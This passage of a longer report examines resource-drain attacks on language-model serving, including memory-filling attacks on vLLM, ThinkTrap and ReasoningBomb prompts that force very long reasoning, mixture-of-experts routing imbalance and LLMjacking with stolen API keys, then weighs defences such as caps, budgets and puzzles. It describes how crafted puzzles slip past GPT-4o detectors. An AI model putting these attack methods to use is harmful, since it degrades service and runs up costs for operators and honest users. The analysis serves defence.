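3. At each further step, the model writes one more token for every request in the batch.
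4. When a reply ends, the server frees its place and memory, and a waiting request can enter at the next step.

A batch of four requests might include three with replies of 100 tokens and one with a reply of 8,000, all written at 50 tokens a second. An older system would admit no new requests for 160 seconds. With continuous batching, three places become free after 2 seconds.

### Long replies on a server with memory to spare

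Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, tested how much long replies delay other users of such a server. They ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with the widely used open-source serving program vLLM on one L40S graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory and a batch size of 16. Even when 50% to 75% of the requests were hostile and drew very long replies, other users' time to first token rose by only about 3% to 5.7%. After the first token, those users' replies arrived about 7% more slowly, because all the running requests read their caches through the same memory connection.

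Wang and colleagues explain the small effect by the way continuous batching works. A hostile request occupies one place for a long time, but the other places keep opening up for new requests. If *B* is the number of places, they give this bound on the average wait that one hostile request adds for another user:

extra wait ≤ (time to read the hostile prompt) / *B*

With 16 places and a prompt that takes 100 milliseconds to read, the extra wait is at most about 6 milliseconds, however long the reply is.

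The bound holds only if the server has free memory and its utilisation stays below 1 − 1/*B*, which is about 94% for 16 places. Long replies can break both conditions. If ten hostile requests arrive each minute and each runs for four minutes, about 40 would be in progress at any time, more than a server with 16 places can hold.

Memory was probably not a constraint in this test. The software could use 90% of the card's memory, and the model takes up about 16 gigabytes, which leaves room for roughly 200,000 tokens of cache. Sixteen requests would each have to hold about 12,500 tokens to fill that space.

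### What happens when memory runs out

Running requests need more memory with every token they generate, so a server can admit a batch that fits and still run out later. New requests then have to wait. By default, vLLM admits them in order of arrival and stops at the first one that doesn't fit. If there is room for 3,000 tokens and the next request needs 10,000, twenty short questions behind it also have to wait, although all of them would fit.

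The requests already in the batch also need space for their next tokens. When no space is left, vLLM evicts the request it admitted most recently, discards its cache and puts it at the front of the queue. To resume, the model has to reprocess the prompt and everything it had written, and the user sees the answer freeze partway through. The work of recomputing can grow with the square of the text's length, though common optimisations reduce it. Some servers copy the cache to ordinary memory instead, which takes time proportional to its size.

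A request that needs space for only a few more tokens can make the server repeat its work on thousands of tokens. While memory stays nearly full, the server may keep evicting and restoring requests and complete few answers.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect with an attack designed to fill memory and keep it nearly full. They used vLLM's default settings and a single card. The table gives ordinary users' average time to first token, in seconds.

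| Model | No attack | Strongest earlier long-reply attack | Memory attack, plain requests | Memory attack, strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 1.80 | 11.05 | 35.95 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 0.13 | 10.55 | 97.83 | 104.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8-billion-parameter version | 0.08 | 13.29 | 5.31 | 16.08 |

The paper gives two ranges for the slowdown. The abstract of the current version reports 75 to 742 times the wait without an attack. Those figures cover plain requests on Qwen and Gemma but leave out the 68-fold increase on the DeepSeek model. The introduction reports 20 to 280 times the wait under earlier attacks, and the survey by Gu and colleagues repeats that range. But the results in the table don't support it as a general comparison. The strongest version of the memory attack made users wait 20 times as long as the strongest earlier attack did on Qwen, 10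 times as long on Gemma and 1.2 times as long on DeepSeek.

The earlier attacks only lengthen replies, but the strongest one on each model still made ordinary users wait 12 to 166 times as long as usual. The weakest, Engorgio, caused no evictions and barely changed the wait. Long replies are therefore nearly harmless to other users only while the server has spare memory.

Delays were also much longer for some users than the averages suggest. On Qwen, plain requests raised the average wait to 11 seconds, but the slowest 1% of users waited at least 400 seconds. Replies that had already started slowed from about 29 tokens a second to about 5. Each attack cost less than a dollar at the prices the researchers assumed. The number of evictions was a poor guide to the harm. An earlier attack on Qwen caused 1,104 evictions and an average wait of 1.8 seconds, while the plain memory attack caused 618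 evictions and the 11-second average wait.

The attack didn't delay users of Llama 3.1, which the researchers ran with a combined limit of 8,192 tokens for prompt and reply. In a simulation based on real traffic, the attack cost 40% less at busy times, when honest users had already filled much of the memory.

### Why the ThinkTrap server failed

The ThinkTrap study by Li and colleagues found a much worse outcome from long replies alone. Ten hostile requests a minute, a rate that commercial services commonly allow, cut a test server's throughput to about 1% of normal. Each prompt kept the server busy for about four minutes. After 80 prompts, memory use on the busiest graphics card had risen from 4 to 8 gigabytes, and many requests failed or timed out.

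| Test | Hardware | Model and software | Limits | Hostile load | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, long replies | One L40S card | Qwen3-8B on vLLM | Batch of 16 | 50–75% of requests | Wait up 3–5.7% |
| Wang and colleagues, full memory | One L40S card | Three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on vLLM | vLLM defaults, longest hostile replies typically 4,000–8,000 tokens | 73 to 555 requests per run | Wait up 68-fold or more |
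| Li and colleagues, main test | Four RTX 2080 Ti cards | 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Transformers library | 32,768 tokens per reply | 10 requests a minute | Throughput about 1%, then failures |

The RTX 2080 Ti is an older consumer card, and Transformers is a general library for running models, unlike vLLM, which is built for serving many users. Li and colleagues don't say whether their server used continuous batching, but its capacity was very small either way. It still slowed down markedly with replies capped at 256 tokens, although ten such replies a minute come to at most 43 tokens a second. It stayed stable only with a cap of 128. For comparison, 16 requests at the normal speed in Wang and colleagues' tests would produce about 460 tokens a second.

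The paper is also inconsistent about the hardware and the request rate. Its introduction attributes the 1% figure to 16 Ascend processors and five requests a minute, but the evaluation describes the four consumer cards and ten requests a minute. In their conference slides, Li and colleagues give 5 to 10 requests a minute.

Better serving software wouldn't necessarily have saved a server with the same output limit. Suppose every hostile reply runs to a cap of *M* tokens, and the server takes *s* seconds per token. Each reply then lasts *M* × *s* seconds and holds *M*/2 tokens of cache on average. If hostile requests arrive at a rate of *r* per second, together they hold

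*r* × *s* × *M*² / 2

tokens of cache. Doubling the cap therefore quadruples the memory that the attack takes up. The next table applies this to ten hostile requests a minute on one L40S card with room for 200,000 tokens, at 0.035 seconds per token.

| Cap on reply length (tokens) | Hostile replies in progress | Cache they hold (tokens) | Share of available memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 6 | 3,100 | 2% |
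| 4,096 | 24 | 49,000 | 24% |
| 8,192 | 48 | 196,000 | 98% |
| 32,768 | 191 | 3.1 million | 16 times what is available |

These figures leave out the prompts, other users and the slowdown under load, so the real demand would be higher. They explain much of the apparent conflict between the two papers, because a modern server can handle a few long replies but not a steady stream of them when the cap on reply length is very high.

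The ThinkTrap result is most relevant to a university or company that runs an open model on a few cards and allows long replies. On a commercial service with thousands of processors, ten requests a minute from one account would be negligible, so an attacker would need many accounts. Neither team tried to overload a commercial service, so their results don't show how large such an attack would have to be.

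### Uneven routing and power demand

An attack can also waste a server's capacity without lengthening any reply. Many large models use a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many smaller networks (the experts) and a router sends each token to a few of them. Operators spread the experts over several processors, and ordinary text keeps all the processors busy. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *RepetitionCurse* that very uniform text sends almost every token to the same experts. The processors that host those experts become a bottleneck, and the others wait.

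On eight-processor servers, this raised the time to first token by 20% to 148%. The share of requests that missed a response-time target rose from 1% to between 1.4% and 13.6%. The survey by Gu and colleagues quotes a 3.06-fold delay for Mixtral-8x7B, which is above the range in the current version of the paper.

If each token uses *k* experts, each processor hosts *E* of them and there are *G* processors, the busiest processor can have at most

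min(*k*, *E*) / (*k*/*G*)

times its fair share of the work. Mixtral-8x7B has eight experts per layer and uses two per token. Across two processors the limit is 2, and across eight it is 4, so splitting the experts more finely for efficiency also raises the worst case. Huang and colleagues recommend limiting the split until servers balance the load better. Servers can also move experts between processors, but they may do so only every ten minutes or so. A cap on reply length doesn't help, because the delay occurs while the model reads the prompt.

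Resource-drain attacks appear, on current evidence, to have little effect on a data centre's electricity supply. *AIDC Microgrid Vulnerability Assessment Under Computing-Power Coordinated Attacks* (Yu, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a data centre with its own solar farm and battery. It assumed that hostile requests could change the centre's power demand by up to 15%, and the electrical system stayed stable. The system became unstable only when an attacker also tampered with the solar equipment's controls.

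Hardware limits the peak power of long or complex requests, but repeated eviction may cause power demand to swing. Measurements in *Smoothing the Ramp, Not the Peak* (2026) show that splitting long prompts into pieces makes power rise more slowly but leaves the peak almost unchanged.

### What an operator can change

Wang and colleagues discuss several changes to the scheduler, the part of the server that decides which request runs next, but they leave full tests to future work. The simplest change is to let small requests pass a large one that doesn't fit in memory. In the earlier example, the twenty short questions would start immediately. But a steady supply of small requests, hostile or not, could keep the large one waiting indefinitely. The server could reserve memory for any request that has waited too long, though this would block the others again for a while.

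Another option is to admit a request only when there is enough memory for its prompt and its expected reply. This makes evictions less likely, but the reply's length isn't known in advance. SGLang, another serving program, reserves space for up to 4,096 future tokens per request. On a server with room for 200,000 tokens, 49 requests can use up all the space even if each reply turns out to be 100 tokens long.

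Wang and colleagues found that this caution made SGLang easier to block in some cases. On Gemma, users waited an average of 267 seconds under an earlier long-reply attack and 212 seconds under the memory attack. A request with a lower cap gets a smaller reservation, so an operator can serve more people by setting realistic caps for each task.

Fair queueing gives the next turn to the user who has received the least service so far. Li and colleagues tested a version of it on a 70-billion-parameter model running on eight Ascend 910B processors, with ten hostile requests arriving each minute. The server paused each reply after 1,024 tokens and sent it to the back of the queue. This kept the service running, whereas a filter that looked for repeated phrases delayed its collapse by only a few dozen prompts.

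Pausing has drawbacks too. It often interrupted honest users with long answers, and Li and colleagues expect several simultaneous attackers to congest the queue anyway. In one place they describe paused replies as saved for later, and in another as terminated. A saved reply still needs memory, on the graphics card or elsewhere, while a terminated one leaves the user without a complete answer.

Fairness between accounts also fails if an attacker opens many accounts. Wang and colleagues suggest giving each customer a memory quota that covers all of their accounts and is too small to fill the cache. Users who work with very long documents would reach the quota first.

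The server could also evict the request that holds the most memory instead of the newest one. It would then be most likely to evict an attacker's long replies, but also an honest user's analysis of a long report, which takes the most computation to restore.

Separate pools protect short requests even when the scheduler fails. If an operator reserves a quarter of the 200,000-token cache for them, that quarter can hold 50 requests of 1,000 tokens each, whatever happens in the rest. The reserved memory sits idle when there are few short requests. The survey by Gu and colleagues describes a system that estimates each request's token use and sends it to a pool of suitable size, so that not every machine has to be prepared for the longest possible request. The system's developers say that preparing a machine this way would cut the number of requests it can handle at once by a factor of 4 to 8.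 A request that looks short but produces a long reply can still enter the wrong pool, so the short pool needs its own hard cap.

Spare capacity helps against every attack in this section, and it helps most when a server is nearly full. In the GateDrain simulation by Gu and colleagues, when attackers sent half of the requests, the cloud model went from 63% busy to fully busy and the delay for the slowest honest requests grew tenfold. When attackers sent 40% of the requests, the model was 93% busy and the delay grew only fivefold.

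Wang and colleagues saw a similar benefit when they spread a model over more graphics cards. Going from two cards to four greatly shortened users' waits, and with eight cards the attack no longer worked. They kept the attack at the same strength, so a stronger one might still succeed. An operator with eight cards instead of two also pays for four times the hardware, even when there is no attack.

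## Setting limits on tokens, money and accounts

Fair scheduling decides whose request runs next, but it doesn't limit how much work a service takes on. For a free service, the most that users can make the operator spend on output in a day is

daily exposure = reply cap × requests per account per day × number of accounts × price per token

It makes sense for the operator to cap each request first, then each account, then total spending, and finally to restrict who may open an account.

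Suppose a free chatbot stops every reply at 8,000 tokens and allows each account 50 requests an hour. One account can still generate 9.6 million tokens a day (8,000 × 50 × 24), and 1,000 accounts can generate 9.6 billion. At $10 per million output tokens, that costs $96,000 a day. A daily budget of 100,000 tokens per account cuts the total to 100 million tokens, or $1,000.

Input needs a limit too. At $1 per million input tokens, a prompt of 100,000 tokens costs 10 cents to read, more than the 8 cents for writing an 8,000-token reply. OWASP's 2025 list recommends limits on input size as well as request limits and user quotas. A budget in money covers input, output and tool charges together, each at its own price.

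### Four ways to keep replies short

Gu and colleagues rank the controls on reply length by how much they guarantee.

| Control | How it works | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cap | The serving software stops the model at a set number of tokens | No reply exceeds that number |
| Statistical stopping rule | The software stops the model when its confidence crosses thresholds fitted to earlier questions | A limit on the error rate, for similar questions |
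| Training for brevity | The developer adjusts the model's weights to favour short reasoning | Nothing, though average length falls |
| Prompt for brevity | An instruction asks the model to be concise | Nothing, though average length falls |

The easiest limit to try is an instruction in the prompt. Gu and colleagues cite Concise CoT, an instruction to reason briefly, which shortened replies by about 48% with almost no loss of accuracy outside mathematics. Another method, TALE, estimates how hard a question is and writes a token budget into the prompt. The model can still write too much under either method, and a customer who controls the prompt can delete the instruction.

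Customers can't remove brevity that a model learned in training. CoT-Valve, one such training method, shortened a model's reasoning on school mathematics from 741 tokens to 225 and lowered accuracy by less than 0.2%. But that result is an average for ordinary questions. If an attack on the same model still reached 8,000 tokens, the amplification factor would rise from about 11 to 36, because only the ordinary reply would be shorter. In Zhang's 2026 survey, most methods of this kind aim to save money in normal use, and few address attacks.

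*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) describes more ambitious, statistical stopping rules. After each paragraph of reasoning, the software compares the model's confidence with two thresholds. If confidence is above the upper one, the model stops and answers. The lower threshold rises as the model uses more tokens, and if confidence falls below it, the software ends the attempt without an answer. The first rule saves tokens on questions the model has already solved, and the second on questions it probably can't solve.

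The operator chooses an acceptable error rate ε instead of a number of tokens. The software then tries many thresholds on a calibration set, a collection of questions with known answers, and measures how often stopping early causes an error. It adds a margin for the small size of the set, discards thresholds whose adjusted error rate exceeds ε, and keeps the one that wastes the fewest tokens. The guarantee is

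P(true error rate ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the small chance that the calibration set was misleading. In a test with 50 calibration questions from a mathematics competition, the error rate on new questions stayed below the target across 40 random splits of the data. Without the margin, many of the runs exceeded it.

The lower threshold matters most when many questions are too hard for the model. Wang and colleagues built a test set with three unsolvable questions for every solvable one. With only the upper threshold, many replies ran to the maximum length because the model never became confident. Adding the lower threshold saved tokens at similar accuracy. It might also cut short replies to an attacker's unanswerable puzzles, but they didn't test any attacks.

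The guarantee depends on new questions resembling the calibration set, and an attacker chooses questions that don't. Even without an attacker, the lower threshold became less reliable when Wang and colleagues calibrated it on short problems and applied it to long ones. The method held up better when they switched between mathematics and science, the only subjects they tested. The method also bounds errors rather than tokens, and its lower threshold is set relative to a maximum budget, so the operator still needs a hard cap.

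*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) presents a related method that starts with a hard cap. The service generates a single reply under a fixed budget, then uses the probabilities of its answer tokens to decide whether to show it. This controls how often users get a wrong answer, averaged over all requests. It could make a low cap less harmful, since the service would withhold many of the bad answers that a tight budget produces.

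### What a cap does to long honest answers

A cap set at the 99th percentile of past reply lengths can still affect many honest users, though operators often want one that almost none will notice. If a service handles 100,000 requests a day and 99% of replies end within 8,000 tokens, a cap at 8,000 cuts off 1,000 replies a day. If long replies were spread evenly, a person who sends 20 requests a day would have at least one reply cut off on about 18% of days.

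The replies that a token cap cuts off are not spread evenly across requests. If a cap cuts off 1,000 replies a day, and all of them are answers to the day's 5,000 hard problems, one hard problem in five is affected. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, wrote an average of 12,662 tokens on school competition mathematics. A tutoring service that ran this model with an 8,000-token cap would cut off answers for many of its best students, even if 99% of replies across the company were unaffected.

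A reasoning model may also reach the cap before it begins its answer. The operator pays 8 cents, and the user gets nothing and probably tries again. In the example, the 1,000 cut replies cost $80 a day, and one retry each would double that. The software can avoid some of this waste by ending the reasoning at 7,000 tokens and leaving 1,000 for the best answer available. Wang and colleagues similarly insert a phrase that starts the final answer when their rule stops a model. An answer produced this way may be wrong, so the service should tell the user that the model stopped early.

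Operators also need to choose carefully which traffic they use to calculate the percentile. If 2% of requests come from attackers and all of those requests run to the existing limit, the 99th percentile equals that limit and the new cap changes nothing. It is safer to calculate the percentile from the requests of long-standing customers.

Caps at the 99th percentile have worked well elsewhere. TrackShield, a defence for camera systems described by Gu and colleagues, limits the number of objects that a tracking stage accepts to the 99th percentile of ordinary counts. Under attack, this cut the stage's delay from 140 milliseconds to 12.6. A road scene has a plausible maximum number of objects, but there is no comparable maximum for the length of reasoning a question needs. Gu and colleagues point out that caps in general do little harm where the quantity has a sensible maximum, and much more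 where nobody knows how hard the next legitimate question will be.

A low cap does help other users. Liu and colleagues sent a mix of short factual questions and ReasoningBomb puzzles to a server with eight graphics processors, which handled one request at a time in order of arrival. The table shows the results when one request in ten was a ReasoningBomb puzzle.

| Cap on reply length (tokens) | Honest requests completed per minute, no attack | Honest requests completed per minute, 10% hostile | Attackers' share of computing time |
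|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 9.65 | 6.90 | 27% |
| 8,000 | 8.69 | 5.73 | 43% |
| 16,000 | 7.89 | 4.36 | 57% |
| 32,000 | 8.52 | 4.28 | 64% |

Even at the lowest cap, attackers used nearly three times their share of computing time. At the highest cap, 1% of requests took up 21% of it. Small differences in the table mean little, because the rates without an attack vary by about a fifth even though the honest questions were the same. The test can't show the drawbacks of a low cap, because short factual questions rarely reach the cap. Liu and colleagues argue that caps as low as 4,000 or 8,000 tokens are often impractical for reasoning models, and that providers frequently choose 16,000 to 32,000.

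A service can let users raise the limit on reply length. It might stop most replies at 8,000 tokens and offer a button that allows 32,000, with the extra tokens counted against the user's daily budget. An attacker can press the button too, but only until the budget runs out.

### Why detecting attacks is not enough

A service that could recognise hostile requests would not have to restrict anyone else. Liu and colleagues tested two detectors with Qwen3-32B as the target. The input detector combined a filter for unusual text with a language model, GPT-4o, that judged whether a prompt seemed designed to cause excessive reasoning. The output detector had GPT-4o read the first 2,000 tokens of the reply. Prompts from the ReasoningBomb attack got past the input detector 99.8% of the time, the output detector 98.7%, and both together 98.4%.

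These detectors barely distinguish hostile puzzles from hard honest questions. Together, they flagged 1.6% of ReasoningBomb's puzzles and 1.1% of ordinary competition problems. At those rates, a service that received 1,000 hostile puzzles and 5,000 hard honest problems in a day would flag 16 of the puzzles and 55 of the honest problems, so more than three-quarters of its alarms would be false.

An attack that consists of a readable, difficult puzzle is likely to be hard to detect, because the text isn't strange, the model's reasoning is on topic, and neither shows an intention to waste computation. Waiting for the whole reply would give the detector more evidence, but the operator would already have paid to generate that reply.

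However, these figures apply only to particular detectors. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer judge might do better. Liu and colleagues also didn't test a detector that follows an account over many requests, which might notice a stream of unrelated puzzles. Their detectors did work against cruder attacks, and the input filter caught every prompt from AutoDoS and Engorgio. Gu and colleagues conclude that the results justify doubts about these detectors, but not a ranking of every future method.

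Their argument for caps doesn't depend on those numbers. An attacker can keep rewriting a prompt until it passes a detector, but a cap applies whatever the prompt says, so rewording doesn't get around it. A cap also restricts honest users whose requests exceed it, and the threshold the operator chooses determines how many. Detection can still reduce the load by removing crude attacks, provided the caps hold when it fails.

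### A budget for each account

A cap on each reply does not limit the number of replies. Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker can stay within every local limit and still overload the service. The operator therefore also needs a total limit for each account, separate quotas for expensive fallbacks, and a task budget wherever one request can start a series of agent steps.

The example's daily budget of 100,000 tokens allows 200 ordinary replies of 500 tokens each, far more than most people need, but only twelve replies at the 8,000-token cap. On a service without that cap, a student working through competition problems at 12,662 tokens each would finish seven. Budgets therefore mainly affect a small number of heavy users, some of whom are the service's most committed customers.

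The software has to count requests in progress as well as finished ones. If it subtracts tokens only when a reply ends, a user with 1,000 tokens left can start 50 requests at once and use up to 400,000 tokens. To prevent this, the software can reserve the maximum number of tokens for each request before it starts and return any that go unused. Near the limit, this method refuses some requests that would have fitted, unless the software lowers the cap on the last reply to match the remaining budget.

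Limits can also adapt to each user's behaviour. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PD3F*, give every user a reputation score. When a reply ends, the software compares its length, running time and use of the graphics processor with those of past ordinary requests. Ordinary short requests raise the score, and requests that look abnormal on both of the system's measures lower it sharply. Users with the highest scores go first, and those who have waited a long time regain some of what they lost. The score also sets how long a reply may become:

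user's cap = minimum + (score / starting score) × (maximum − minimum)

The lowest cap is twice the average reply length. With an average of 500 tokens and a maximum of 8,000, a user whose score has fallen to half its starting value gets a cap of 4,500. This is a soft cap. Once a reply passes it, the software makes the end-of-sequence token more likely, and more likely still if the reply repeats itself. The model may still continue to the maximum, which has to be a hard cap.

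Zhang and colleagues tested the system on their own servers with six open models and three older attacks. Their main experiments simulated ten users who each sent five requests. Under AutoDoS, the system gave ordinary users nearly 500% higher throughput than handling requests in order of arrival, and about 200% higher than simply having users take turns. Total throughput rose much less, to between 1.2 and 2.6 times the order-of-arrival rate.

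Without an attack, PD3F served ordinary users faster than handling requests in order of arrival did on four of the six models. On the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, however, their throughput fell 40%, from 0.63 to 0.38. That result contradicts Zhang and colleagues' description of the system as preserving normal performance. An operator should test it on ordinary traffic before relying on it.

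An attacker could also avoid the penalty by using each account only once, because a new user's starting score allows the maximum length and the software can't judge a request until it ends. The reported accuracy of over 99% in identifying attacks comes from a comparison with standard tests such as school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and short programs. Nobody has shown that the system can tell a ReasoningBomb puzzle from competition mathematics, and a person who often needs long answers could lose priority for that reason alone.

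### How Anthropic tightened its subscriptions

In July 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, responded to heavy use on its flat-rate plans by announcing weekly limits, in addition to the existing limit that reset every five hours. It expected the new limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. In the announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, the company wrote that some customers ran its coding tool continuously and that one had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan". If that means $20,000, the usage was worth 100 times the fee.

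Anthropic also gave account sharing and the resale of access as reasons for the limits, according to a copy of its e-mail to subscribers that tankenmate (2025) posted in *Anthropic introduces new weekly limits for paid subs*. The limits took effect on 28 August. One weekly limit covered all models and another covered only Claude Opus 4, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic will set new weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers starting August* (2025). Anthropic estimated that subscribers would get 40 to 80 hours a week of the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4, and less if they ran several copies of the tool at once.

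A weekly limit restricts nonstop use that a five-hour limit allows. A week has about 34 five-hour periods, and a program that runs nonstop can use up the allowance in every one of them. Someone who fills two periods each working day uses only ten. A weekly allowance equal to twelve full periods would not affect that person but would cut the program's use by almost two-thirds.

Many developers objected that the change punished a larger group for what a few had done, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul*. Companies with long-running projects could also reach the limits much sooner. Anthropic called the nonstop uses remarkable and said it wanted to support them. This nonstop use was not strictly a resource-drain attack, since the subscribers wanted the output, but the same limit would stop an attacker with one subscription.

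### A ceiling on total spending

Even when each account has a budget, total spending can grow with the number of accounts. If the attackers in the first example open 10,000 accounts instead of 1,000, the bill rises from $1,000 a day to $10,000 without any account breaking a rule. Only a limit on the whole service prevents this.

With a spending ceiling, the software refuses new work once spending reaches the limit. Many operators instead set up an alert, which sends a message when spending passes some amount and leaves the decision to a person, who may be asleep. Without account budgets, the 1,000 accounts in the example spend $4,000 an hour. If the alert arrives at 11 p.m. and somebody reads it at 7 a.m., the delay costs $32,000.

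However, an attacker can shut the service down by pushing spending to the ceiling. Suppose that 5,000 honest users of the chatbot cost $500 a day in total, and the operator sets a ceiling of $1,500. An attacker with 2,000 accounts can use up each account's 100,000-token budget within 15 minutes, even at 50 requests an hour. The service would hit its ceiling after about 11 minutes, and honest users would have no chatbot for the rest of the day. Without a ceiling, the day would cost $2,500 and the chatbot would keep running.

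In this case the ceiling saves $1,000, but users lose nearly a day of service. It would save much more if a software fault switched off the account budgets, because the same 2,000 accounts could then spend $192,000 in a day. An operator who already has account budgets can therefore set the ceiling well above normal spending, at an amount the company could afford to lose.

Separate spending ceilings for new and established accounts reduce the damage to honest users. The operator might allow a total of $1,000 a day for accounts older than a month and $500 for newer ones. Attackers with new accounts could then shut out other newcomers but not established users, though they could get around this by opening their accounts a month early. A service that reaches a ceiling can stay partly available. OWASP recommends that systems lose functions gradually under heavy load, and a retailer's chatbot could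 switch to prepared answers or to a small model with its own ceiling.

### Who may open an account

Each hostile account in the example can consume $1 of computation a day, so an account that lasts 30 days before the operator closes it can cost the operator up to $30. Checking e-mail addresses barely slows an attacker who only wants to cause expense, because an address costs almost nothing. If checking phone numbers raises the price of an account to 50 cents, the operator can still lose 60 times what the attacker pays.

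Giving new accounts a smaller token allowance is often more effective than vetting them more strictly. If accounts start at 10,000 tokens a day and reach 100,000 after a month of ordinary use, 1,000 new accounts cost the service at most $100 a day instead of $1,000. Honest newcomers can still get 20 ordinary replies a day but only one long one, so a person who signs up with a difficult problem will get a poor first impression.

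Stricter identity checks, such as requiring a bank card or an official document, make it harder for one person to hold many accounts. They do not stop attackers who buy stolen identities or take over existing accounts. They also exclude people who lack a card or valid papers, and may deter people who want to ask about health or legal problems anonymously. The operator must also protect the documents it collects.

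Some services limit each internet address instead, which requires no account. *TLS Client Puzzles Extension* (Nygren, 2016), an internet draft on protecting encrypted connections, gives two reasons why rate limits are an incomplete defence. They work best when a few machines attack one server, and much less well when many machines each send a little traffic to a large pool of servers. Good and bad clients may also share an address, so the server treats them alike. If a school with 500 pupils had a single address and a budget of 100,000 tokens a day, an equal share would be 200 tokens per pupil.

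Prepayment prevents customers from using a pay-per-token service on credit and never paying, provided the software checks the balance before each request. Stolen cards are an exception, because the bank may later reverse the payment. A flat subscription is also paid in advance, but the Anthropic case shows that it doesn't limit the provider's costs unless it also caps usage.

A company with a public chatbot can cap its spending by prepaying for the AI service. Visitors still pay nothing, so an attacker among them drains the company's balance, and the chatbot may shut down early when the balance runs out. Automatic top-ups remove the cap. Charging visitors in advance would also turn away many of the people a free service hopes to reach.

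### Making the sender's computer work first

Client puzzles require computing time from each visitor instead of money. Juels and Brainard (1999) proposed them in *Client Puzzles* for use against attackers who fill a server's memory with connection requests they never complete. They compared such an attacker to a saboteur who books every table in a restaurant under false names. Suppose the restaurant has 40 tables, takes bookings at most one day ahead and asks each caller to solve a puzzle that takes an hour. A real guest has to solve only one puzzle, but a saboteur working alone can solve at most 24 a day, too few to fill the restaurant.

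On a computer, the puzzle works like this:

1. The server combines a secret, the time and the client's request, and runs them through a hash, a function that is easy to calculate and practically impossible to reverse. The result is a number *X*.
2. It hashes *X* again to get *Y*, and sends the client *Y* together with *X*, leaving out *k* of *X*'s binary digits.
3. The client tries combinations of the missing digits until one of them produces *Y*. This takes up to 2^*k* attempts and about half that on average.
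4. The client returns the solution with the time and the request. The server recalculates *X* from its secret, checks the solution and starts the real work.

Each extra digit doubles the client's work, while the server's work stays tiny. With *k* = 20, the client needs about half a million attempts on average. The server doesn't have to store anything while it waits, can send puzzles only during an attack, and can make them harder as the attack grows. The drawback, according to Juels and Brainard, is that clients need special software, such as a browser plug-in. They thought the method most suitable for internal networks.

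*Using Client Puzzles to Protect TLS* (Dean and Stubblefield, 2001) later applied the idea to internet connections. It measured processor load and delay on a secure web server and concluded that puzzles were a viable protection. A newer draft that Juels co-wrote, *TLS Client Puzzles Extension* (Venhoek, Bokslag and colleagues, 2024), would let a server ask clients to do a chosen amount of computation before the server performs expensive cryptographic operations.

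The main objection to puzzles is that attackers may have more computing power than users. A post on the Shostack + Friends Blog (2009) makes this point about using puzzles as postage for e-mail. Honest senders often use limited devices such as smartphones, while spammers use servers they have broken into. A puzzle that takes a hijacked server one second might take an old phone ten.

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not To Work*, checked proof-of-work puzzles against the number of e-mails that real machines send. Only 1.56% of the machines sent more than 250 a day. But spammers' machines run around the clock, so a puzzle that holds them to 250 a day limits every machine to about 11 an hour. People send their e-mail in fewer hours, and 13% of real senders exceeded that rate. Laurie and Clayton also expected some spammers to earn enough to buy extra computers, and others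 to hijack them.

AI services face a further difficulty because the work that the puzzle protects is expensive. If an attacker can rent a processor core for 4 cents an hour and an 8,000-token reply costs the operator 8 cents, a puzzle would have to take two hours to cost the attacker as much as the reply costs the operator. No honest visitor would wait that long for a chatbot. A ten-second puzzle is more tolerable, but one core can solve 8,640 of them in a day, so the attacker could spend 96 cents on the core and trigger replies that cost the operator $691.

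Computational puzzles at sign-up add little to an attacker's costs. If opening an account takes five minutes of computation, 1,000 accounts cost about $3.30 in rented processor time. A puzzle could still slow down someone with a single machine and no budget, and an operator could require one from anonymous visitors during an attack. People with old phones would wait longest, so a service might let them sign in instead.

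## Watching for stolen access and unexpected bills

Reply caps and account budgets in a service's own software apply only to requests that pass through that software. A person who copies the operator's API key, the string of characters that tells a model provider which account to charge, can send requests straight to the provider, which treats them as the operator's own. Security researchers call this LLMjacking. The largest losses that companies and journalists have documented so far came from this kind of stolen access, not from crafted prompts.

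The thief may want the model's output, to use or sell, or may only want to leave the owner with a large bill. The invoice looks the same in both cases, but the two respond differently to defences. A reseller gives up once getting and keeping access costs more than customers will pay. Someone who wants to hurt the owner doesn't need to make a profit, so the same obstacles may not be enough.

### Stolen keys and the people who resell them

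The most detailed account of the trade is *The Rise of LLMJacking*, which Google Threat Intelligence Group published on 2 November 2026 with Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Mandiant had handled cases in financial services, retail, technology and transport. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* quotes the report's findings that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents, and that some organisations had lost as much as $1 million by the time they cut off the thieves.

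Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a thief who made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in token costs. If those calls account for the whole bill, each cost just under $2, over 300 times the price of the ordinary chatbot request in the earlier examples. The people who used the stolen access were probably running expensive models on long documents or agent tasks.

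Those keys supplied Jet Night, a service that sells unlimited access to leading models for about $60 a month. Comparable legitimate subscriptions cost $100 to $250, and Google's researchers think Jet Night can make a profit only with stolen keys. They call such businesses LLM Mixers. One group breaks into companies, and another pools the stolen access and sells it to subscribers. Jet Night has announced several outages, which probably happened because victims found the thefts and cancelled their keys.

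LB.ua (2026), in *FT*, relays Financial Times findings that underground sellers offer access at discounts of up to 97%. Some sellers replace blocked accounts for free. At a 97% discount, $1 million of stolen computation brings in only $30,000, so a thief who only wants money can cost the victim about 33 times what the thief earns. The size of a bill is therefore weak evidence of whether anyone meant to do harm.

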